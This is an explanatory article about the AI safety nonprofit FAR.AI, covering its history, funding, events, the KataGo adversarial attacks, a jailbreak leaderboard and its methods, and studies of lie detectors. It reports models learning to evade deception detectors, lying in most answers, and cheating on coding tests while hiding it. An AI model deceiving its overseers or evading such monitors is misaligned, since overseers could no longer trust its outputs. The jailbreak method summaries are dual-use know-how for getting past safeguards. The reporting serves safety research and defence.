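# FAR.AI: Adam Gleave's AI safety research nonprofit, its work and its leaders' views

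## What is FAR.AI, who runs it and who pays for it?

FAR.AI is an American nonprofit that studies how advanced AI systems fail and how to make them safer. Adam Gleave, its chief executive, and Karl Berzins, its president, co-founded it in 2022. Its researchers attack AI models to find their weaknesses and study what goes on inside them. It also organises conferences, gives grants to outside academics and runs a shared office in Berkeley, California. Philanthropic donors supply nearly all of its income. It also does paid testing and consulting, and in February 2026 it announced a contract to assess models for the European Commission.

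Much of FAR.AI's research concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well an AI system keeps working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Even very capable systems can lack it. FAR.AI first drew wide press coverage by showing that a superhuman Go program loses to an opponent trained to exploit its blind spots. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or adding a separate filter that checks its answers. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, based on its internal activity, and FAR.AI has recently used it to look for signs that a model is being deceptive.

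### From hiring service to research institute

Gleave and three other researchers announced the organisation in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, or FAR. "Alignment" means making AI systems act as people intend. The four wrote in *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're Hiring!)* that many academics and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them, while talented people hoping to enter the field had no way to do so. FAR would offer "a technical team as a service" by recruiting, training and managing engineers and science writers and lending them to safety researchers free of charge.

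Despite its name, the fund provided labour, not money. At first the main beneficiaries were its four leaders: Gleave and Scott Emmons, both doctoral students at Berkeley; Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia; and Ethan Perez, who had just finished a doctorate at New York University. Two professors' laboratories, at Cambridge and Berkeley, were trying out the service.

Gleave's CV lists him as chief executive from January 2022, and EA Forum's *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)* (2022) dates the public announcement to 6 July. FAR was not a separate legal entity until it incorporated in October, and until then its sponsor was Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that takes outside projects under its own tax status, according to FAR.AI's policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. The July announcement does not mention Berzins and was still advertising for an operations manager, but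 FAR.AI counts him as a co-founder.

The name had become FAR AI by December 2022, and the organisation has changed how it describes itself as its work has changed. *Operations Manager* (2022), a job advertisement from its first summer, presented FAR as a nonprofit "supporting the AI alignment research community". A later mission statement, still on Charity Navigator's *FAR AI, Inc*, put the organisation's own choice of research first, with a plan to pursue agendas "too resource-intensive for academia but not yet ready for commercialization by industry". For a time, one version of its website carried the description *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit*. By late 2026 it called itself "an AI security research and adoption non-profit". FAR.AI uses "adoption" to mean getting developers and governments to use what researchers find, through testing before release, consulting, advice to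 officials and public rankings of how safe models are.

FAR.AI did research from the start, on a small scale. The July 2022 post advertised for engineers to work on topics that included testing "narrowly superhuman systems, such as KataGo". FAR.AI's researchers later beat KataGo, which is a Go program.

### The people

Gleave studied computer science at Cambridge, interned twice at the trading firm Jane Street and spent most of a year at GSA Capital, a quantitative hedge fund. From 2017 to 2022 he did a PhD at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, with a thesis on getting automated systems to act reliably in line with human preferences. During those years he also interned twice at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He worked with Jan Leike on evaluating reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train AI systems to do what people want, and with Geoffrey Irving on measuring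 how uncertain such models are. He was also first author of a 2020 paper on adversarial policies, which are ways of playing trained to exploit the weaknesses of one particular opponent. The Go work applied the same idea to a much stronger opponent.

Gleave was also one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund from February 2020 to January 2022, who together directed over $6 million in grants. In November 2025, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that also supports FAR.AI, made him one of its early-career fellows (*Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, 2025).

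Berzins was chief operating officer until the winter of 2025–26, when he became president. The newsletter that announced the change, *From Discovery to Deployment*, introduced Vits Voronkov as his successor, but by July 2026 Boston Nyer was chief operating officer. Edward Yee is chief growth officer. Kellin Pelrine, head of technology for frontier safety, has worked on much of the organisation's attack research. He co-wrote the Go paper, was first author of a 2023 study of weaknesses in the interfaces to OpenAI's GPT-4, and co-wrote later work on how small amounts of bad training data corrupt a model.

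Gleave is the only one of the four leaders of 2022 who remains on the staff. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, the staff page, lists Shi among the outside collaborators. It also lists Gleave, Lawrence Chan (secretary) and Sawyer Bernath (treasurer) as the three board members. The organisation has since also named Bri Treece as a board member.

### The money

Funders committed more than $30 million to FAR.AI during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main supporters as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund (supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body).

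The support was less evenly spread than "multi-funder" suggests. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* contains a copy of Coefficient Giving's grant entry, which records a single award of $28,675,000 over three years in September 2025. Unless the total was well above $30 million, Coefficient Giving provided around nine-tenths of it.

Open Philanthropy had funded FAR.AI from the beginning. An early grant gave the Fund for Alignment Research $463,693 for projects led by Perez on misalignment in language models. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records a $625,000 grant in December 2022 and mentions a further $2.4 million in 2024 for independent researchers mentored by Perez. Two more awards came in April 2024, one of $2.16 million over three years for general support (Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*) and one of $1.8 million over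 two years for events and outreach (Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*).

American charities file an annual tax return, Form 990, and FAR.AI's returns show how fast it has grown. Siviq, a website that reproduces the data fields of these returns, gives the following figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $8.08 million | $24.29 million |
| Donations and grants received | $7.65 million | $23.25 million |
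| Earned revenue | $0.34 million | $0.43 million |
| Investment and other income | $0.09 million | $0.61 million |
| Total spending | $2.80 million | $8.60 million |
| Net assets at year's end | $6.77 million | $22.46 million |

FAR.AI's revenue in 2024 was almost three times its spending. This is probably because some grants were meant to last several years, since donors had restricted the use of $14.8 million of the assets FAR.AI held at the end of that year. It had 22 employees in 2024. Gleave's total pay was $237,894 and Berzins's was $190,914.

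According to its 2024 return, FAR.AI spent $2.96 million on its own research, about a third of its total spending. It spent $4.56 million on events, grants to others and the Berkeley office combined.

The 2025 funding should shift that balance. FAR.AI said in January 2026 that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance team to work with policymakers on how to check developers' safety claims, and train over 20 fellows annually. Six months later its staff page listed 20 people under "technical staff", including some engineers and managers, so it was still well short of 30 researchers.

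### Conferences, an office, grants and a government contract

FAR.AI's largest regular events are the Alignment Workshops. It has held several of them just before a major machine-learning conference, when many researchers are already in town. The first under FAR.AI's name took place in New Orleans in December 2023, with $166,500 from Open Philanthropy. Workshops in Vienna and the San Francisco Bay Area followed in 2024. According to FAR.AI's *News* page, over 150 people attended in Singapore in 2025 and over 300 in San Diego that December. More than 200 people attended in London in March 2026, and a workshop was held in Seoul on 6 July 2026.

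A second series, Technical Innovations for AI Policy, brings engineers and officials together in Washington. The first conference, on 31 May and 1 June 2025, drew over 150 people to discuss topics such as export controls and devices that track the location of AI chips. The second, on 30 and 31 March 2026, drew over 200. FAR.AI also runs much smaller meetings on single problems. At one in San Francisco in February 2026, about 25 researchers met to work out how to detect deception by AI systems. *The Deception Problem* (2026) says they came from leading AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent groups. FAR.AI and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, co-host ControlConf, a conference on keeping AI systems in check even when nobody can be sure they are trustworthy. About 200 people attended in April 2026.

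FAR.Labs, FAR.AI's shared office in Berkeley, was open by 2023 and had 40 members at the end of that year. Open Philanthropy contributed $280,000 to it. In 2024 the office cost $1.14 million and hosted 40 to 50 members. It also held weekly seminars and took in new organisations through a team-in-residence programme. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer-term members pay rates that FAR.AI sets to cover its operating costs. The seminars were still running in early 2026, when FAR.AI had recently posted talks by speakers from Apollo Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere.

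The grant programme draws on $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI accepts only researchers nominated by established experts, and *Grantmaking* cites "limited evaluation capacity" as the reason. Nomination saves staff time but favours people the experts already know, and FAR.AI has said it plans to open public calls for proposals. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, to find ways of explaining the decisions of AI systems that surpass people at chess or Go. In 2024 the programme paid out $1.46 million, up from $45,000 in grants the year before. The tax return records that whole sum as going to Europe.

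The Safe AI Forum, a former FAR.AI programme, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements about extreme risks. Participants called for "red lines" in AI development at the Beijing meeting in March 2024, and for emergency preparedness at the Venice meeting that September. The forum developed under FAR.AI's legal and financial sponsorship, as FAR.AI had under another charity's, and in May 2025 FAR.AI announced that the forum had become an independent nonprofit.

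FAR.AI's newest line of work is for the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. On 2 February 2026 FAR.AI announced that the office had chosen it to lead a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with SaferAI and SecureBio as its main partners. Over about a year, the consortium is due to describe how AI models could help someone produce weapons of these kinds, build benchmarks for those scenarios, assess leading models and test whether proposed safeguards reduce the danger.

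### How independent is it?

FAR.AI publicly assesses companies that it also works with. In 2025 its researchers found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that they helped both companies reduce the risks. FAR.AI also receives money from the AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10 million that the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes as a joint initiative of leading developers and philanthropists. The fund's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026 FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood attack while Google's and xAI's did not.

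That ranking could reflect favouritism towards collaborators, or it could be that companies that let outsiders attack their models end up with better safeguards. The ranking alone cannot settle which. The evidence against favouritism is that Google, a backer of the AI Safety Fund, did badly, and that FAR.AI has been publishing attacks on OpenAI's products since 2023.

Under its consulting policy, FAR.AI charges commercial developers market rates where practical, arguing that cheap testing would amount to a charitable subsidy for private firms. Income from these developers may not exceed 10% of FAR.AI's total annual revenue, and its leadership must approve each engagement. FAR.AI also promises to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from this consulting, but the page containing that promise gives no figure.

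Tax returns show that earned revenue of every kind was 4.2% of FAR.AI's total revenue in 2023 and 1.8% in 2024, so consulting for developers must have been well within the limit in both years. The limit is looser than it sounds, because it rises with donations. In 2024 it would have allowed $2.4 million, a tenth of revenue and nearly as much as FAR.AI spent on its own research that year. The cap also covers charities "acting on behalf of for-profit developers", and it is unclear whether FAR.AI counts the AI Safety Fund as one. Given the fund's size and its many grantees, the amount it gave FAR.AI is probably small compared with Coefficient Giving's.

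Confidentiality seems the harder problem. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements and hand over the intellectual property in its contract work, and it acknowledges that it often cannot discuss its results on unreleased models. It keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this. It will withhold a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, for instance while a vulnerability remains unfixed, but not to spare a company commercial embarrassment. It also refuses any agreement that would stop it commenting on publicly available models. Outsiders may still never learn what FAR.AI found in a model before release, even if it comments on the model afterwards. The European contract makes this problem more serious, because FAR.AI now advises the office that supervises the companies whose secrets it may be keeping.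 FAR.AI's policy allows it to involve oversight bodies "when warranted", but it acknowledges there that non-disclosure agreements can limit public reporting.

FAR.AI gets far more money from Coefficient Giving than from any AI developer. Its leaders evidently see this dependence as a weakness, since FAR.AI asked readers of its early 2026 newsletter for introductions to funders "outside the traditional AI safety space".

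## How easily can strong AI systems be beaten or misused, by FAR.AI's tests?

In FAR.AI's tests, strong AI systems have mostly been far easier to beat than their normal performance suggests. Its researchers beat a Go program that no human can match in ordinary play. In July 2026, they found ways to get dangerous help from two leading language models, at an average cost of under $300 each. Two other models withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried.

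### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when FAR.AI's researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead through the promising sequences of moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

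In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether KataGo had lost its weaknesses by learning through games against itself. One might expect it to, because any trick that worked would turn up in the training games and KataGo would learn to counter it.

They froze the strongest KataGo network of the time so that it could not learn from its defeats, then trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary had to obey the normal rules of Go. It could run any position through KataGo's network and use the output, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. It started with a random network that would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so the team first matched it with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a set threshold, it moved on to a harder opponent. Once it could beat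 the newest version, they gradually let KataGo search more.

The training differed from self-play in two ways. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. It also learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not copy it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. But it won by exploiting a quirk of scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computer Go, skip that step, so even a dead stone can stop the area around it from counting as the opponent's territory. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's area. When KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed too and won on points.

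Human players would have judged most of those games as wins for KataGo, so the attack arguably beat the scoring rule and not the player. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo had trained under these rules and was using them in the games. They answered the objection more convincingly by barring KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. When they repeated the training against it, the new adversary won by capturing stones.

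The new adversary exploits what the researchers call the cyclic weakness. In a typical position, KataGo's stones form a closed ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, and more of the adversary's stones surround the ring from outside. When only one empty point next to the ring is left, the adversary plays there, captures the whole ring and gains a lead that KataGo cannot overcome. Amateurs easily learn to avoid this. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

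More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's search, in visits per move | Adversary's win rate, patched KataGo | Adversary's win rate, ordinary KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (1,048 games) | 100% (1,000 games) |
| 4,096 | 95.7% (1,052 games) | 97.3% (1,000 games) |
| 1 million | not given | 82% (50 games) |
| 10 million | not given | 72% (50 games) |

According to a later FAR.AI paper, play becomes superhuman at 64 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so search on that scale is not a practical defence.

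The adversary loses to human amateurs, which is good evidence that it found a specific flaw in KataGo rather than becoming a stronger Go program. Training it still took substantial computing power, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

Once someone has found the flaw, others can exploit it with much less effort. With no further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and would not be expected to win any games against these programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned to play the attack by hand after studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without any help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage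 that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded quickly. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits.

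In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues asked whether any straightforward defence would last. They began with Wu's method, after KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training as before. One new adversary used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then relying on the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this trick and of a new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the May 2024 network.

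For their second defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. Each new KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, but remained weak against the next one.

The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. So the team trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but had the same weakness.

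| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023) | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
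| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The adversary trained separately against the arms-race version almost stopped winning once its opponent searched more, whereas the original adversary had still performed well against more search. But training the new adversary took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it attacked, and developing the two-stone trick took 6%. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is to blame, since a program that only plays its equals may never explore the positions in which it fails.

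The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, two and a half years ago. A determined attacker could still win more than half the games against it, even when it searched heavily. Further training may have made KataGo more robust since then. The researchers found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and thought that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The bottleneck in their arms race was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

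Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the program is far better than any human. If defences fail there, they will probably be harder to get right for systems that accept any text. But the attacker in these experiments could practise indefinitely against an opponent that never changed. A company that runs its own model can watch for attacks and update its defences, which Tseng and colleagues suggest trying in Go too. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) once people have their own copies.

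### Putting a price on language-model safeguards

From 2023 on, FAR.AI found that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can remove the model's safeguards. Its paper *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that larger language models were not reliably harder to attack unless they had also been trained to resist attacks. This training helped larger models more than small ones.

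The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found something similar with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk FAR.AI has published, Davies reported that models' capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Resistance depended instead on how much work the developer had put into safeguards. If so, companies with equally capable models could differ a great deal in security.

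FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, measures that difference. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. They assembled 360 harmful requests, called "attacker goals", 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests, and outside experts had checked that these were realistic and had no innocent use. The other half were plainer requests with obvious harmful intent.

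The team combined mostly public techniques into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining attacks on a larger sample, then on the full set. FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

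Three automated graders, all running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, rated how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the harmful content on a prepared checklist it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a successful jailbreak. When FAR.AI's own red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand, the graders agreed with them on 89%. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the jailbreak counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

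A model's score is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

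The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because 1,000 failures do not prove that the next attack would fail too. The lowest price was $24, for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Expert attacks produced a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.3 but not on Grok 4.5, though random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

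FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably get usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends meeting it through defence in depth, stacking several imperfect protections so that one catches what another misses. These might include filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that the standard is fair because other developers already run such defences in their products. Two of the four models met it, which supports that argument. FAR.AI stresses that passing does not make a model secure.

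### How far to trust the ranking

The main limit is that the team fixed all the attacks in advance and did not adjust them to a model's answers. Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not set the hardest possible test. In the Go experiments, KataGo's defences stopped the old adversary completely but failed against one that had trained on the new version. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could also fail against attacks adapted to them. The UK institute had broken every system it tested by the time of Davies's talk, though one took seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a model six months older.

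The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. Version 1 of the leaderboard also leaves out open-weight models, which Davies described as 15 times easier to break than closed ones, so it probably omits the weakest models an attacker could use.

Google responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, pointed out that some jailbreaks are more serious than others. SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment. Shah has a point, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have made an attacker more capable. Timm and colleagues reply that the gap between the models is too large for this to change the ranking,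 and cite recent research in which capable models kept their abilities when jailbroken. That seems right for the ranking, but it doesn't show how much danger each jailbreak adds. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a severity scale that would help. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

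FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but no second edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all have newer models, and other public trackers cover some of them. The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Google still trails OpenAI on this measure. The estimates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

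Grok may have improved much more. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, the lowest on its leaderboard, compared with 98.01 for Claude Fable 5. A later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31. F5 sells security products and uses its own tests, so these scores don't show that Grok would now pass FAR.AI's. But the higher score fits FAR.AI's claim that a developer can close much of the gap with known methods.

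None of these figures show whether a model has become safer by refusing too much. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get the top score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a rival index on 1 December that also scores how often a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects.

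## Can a model's internals show how it plans and when it deceives?

A model's internals can show both to some extent. FAR.AI's researchers found a plan inside a network that plays a puzzle game, and could predict the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. They can also often tell from a large language model's internal activity when it is stating something it has reason to believe is false. But these lie detectors can be unreliable on data unlike their training examples, and models can learn to evade them.

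### Finding concepts and plans

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers. These are hard to interpret, partly because a network can spread many concepts over a smaller number of neurons, which researchers call superposition. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman tried to solve this by changing the network. Taufeeque worked at FAR.AI and the other two at Stanford.

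The researchers added "codebooks" to the layers of trained networks. A codebook is a library of patterns, called codes. The network compares a layer's activity with every code and passes on only the sum of the few most similar ones, so each code is either on or off. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to learn useful codes and adapt to this restriction.

This made the network somewhat less accurate. A language model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, predicted the next word or word fragment correctly 50.52% of the time. With eight codes active in each codebook, its accuracy fell to 46.68%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. But the codes let the researchers steer the network. When they switched on codes that had responded to football, the share of its texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

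Using codes reduced accuracy much more in a smaller test, where the researchers knew exactly what the network had to track. They trained it on sequences from a simple machine with 100 possible states. Codes identified the current state with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping in the codes for another state made the network predict as if the machine were in that state. But this version allowed only one code at a time, and 63.65% of the steps it generated were legal, compared with 96.77% for the original network. Allowing 128 codes restored almost all of the lost accuracy, but left far more codes to interpret at each step.

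In the Sokoban studies, researchers looked for a plan inside a network that nobody had redesigned to make it readable. A Sokoban player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It had learned by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure like KataGo's.

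The network solved more levels when it could process the starting position for a few extra steps before moving. This suggests that it was planning, since extra time would not help a network that only reacted to the current board. As further evidence, the researchers found an internal representation of the network's future actions that reached about 50 steps ahead and causally influenced its moves. Over the first few steps, this plan became longer and better.

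The network sometimes paced in cycles at the start of a level. The researchers found that these seemingly wasted moves gave it extra steps in which to compute, and that training had encouraged them. The researchers also used what they had learned to make the network work on much larger puzzles than it had trained on.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out part of the mechanism. The network's memory resembles a stack of maps of the level. Some of these maps, the "path channels", each stand for one direction of movement. High activity at a square means a box there will get pushed in that direction. The network builds its plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. It puts negative values at obstacles, presumably to keep the paths from running through them. This is strong evidence that ordinary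 trial-and-error training can produce planning, but the explanation is still incomplete, even for a network that plays only one game.

Internal activity can also help researchers find the training data behind a behaviour. The usual tools, influence functions, start from an example of the behaviour and estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to it. FAR.AI's Concept Influence method, published in February 2026, starts instead from the model's representation of a concept, such as "evil". Simple approximations of the method matched or beat standard influence functions and ran over 20 times faster. *The Deception Problem* reports that the researchers also used the method to select fine-tuning data that improved performance as much as the full dataset did. The approximations get worse when the data shift significantly, which could be a problem for developers investigating a surprising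 behaviour, because they may not have closely matching data.

### Lie detectors in training

FAR.AI's recent work on internals is mostly about deception. Its deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that unless developers can reliably detect deception, they cannot trust safety tests to show how a model is inclined to behave.

Ordinary training can encourage deception. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If a labeller prefers a pleasing answer without noticing that it is false, the model learns to give more answers like it. Experts could check everything, but that would cost too much. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a cheaper method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). It works as follows:

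1. Trusted reviewers label a small share of the answers, 5% in this study, as truthful or deceptive.
2. Developers use those labels to train a lie detector, or probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is being deceptive.
3. The detector checks the remaining answers. Trusted reviewers judge the ones it flags, and cheaper labellers judge the rest.
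4. The model trains on the combined judgements.

The weakness is that training still rewards a lie if the detector misses it. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. They then used a standard formula to turn scores into choices, which gives an undetected lie a chance of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, of being chosen over the truth.

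For the experiments, they built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its chief financial officer asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. In the deceptive answer, the assistant says nothing has, even though its instructions describe the incident.

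The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Its honesty after training depended first on the detector's accuracy. The researchers trained some models with GRPO, a method in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in most of their answers, often in more than 85%. One model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies was deceptive in only 8% of its answers.

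The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from answers written in advance, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy, probably because the model cannot try out different lies and learn which ones the detector misses. Penalising the model for moving too far from an honest original also helped. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the model told undetected lies in about 90% of answers under a weak penalty, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero.

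Even when models had learned to evade the detector, many of their lies scored just low enough to pass but still well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught more of these lies but also raised more false alarms.

Training against a detector can teach a model to hide its deception rather than stop deceiving. In a February 2026 study of models that cheated on coding tests, FAR.AI's researchers suppressed such hiding by combining a high penalty for detected lies with a tight limit on how much the model could change from an honest original version.

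### What the reviewers catch

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and lies in 1,000 of them. A detector that flags 70% of the lies sends 700 to the reviewers and misses 300, while one that flags 90% misses only 100. But the reviewers must also read any of the 9,000 honest answers that the detector flags by mistake.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, measured how often this happens. They compared detectors trained on DolusChat with detectors trained on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and used all of them on DolusChat answers. The table applies some of their false-alarm rates to the example, with each detector set to flag 90% of lies:

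| Model family | Detector's training data | Honest answers flagged | Answers to review | Share of reviewed answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 927 | 97% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 2,160 | 42% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 1,071 | 84% |
| Qwen | MASK | 67% | 6,930 | 13% |

The reviewers catch the same 900 lies in every row, but in the last row they have to read more than two-thirds of all the answers, so the detector saves them little work. A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on text written by other models but the model was fine-tuned on its own answers. At high detection rates, the detector for an 8-billion-parameter model then flagged more than half of all truthful answers.

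When the detector's training data did match, the method worked better on larger models. With detectors that caught 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were undetected lies after training, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. The 2025 study had found no clear effect of size, but its largest model had only 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues explain that honest and deceptive answers are easier for the detector to tell apart in the internal activity of larger models.

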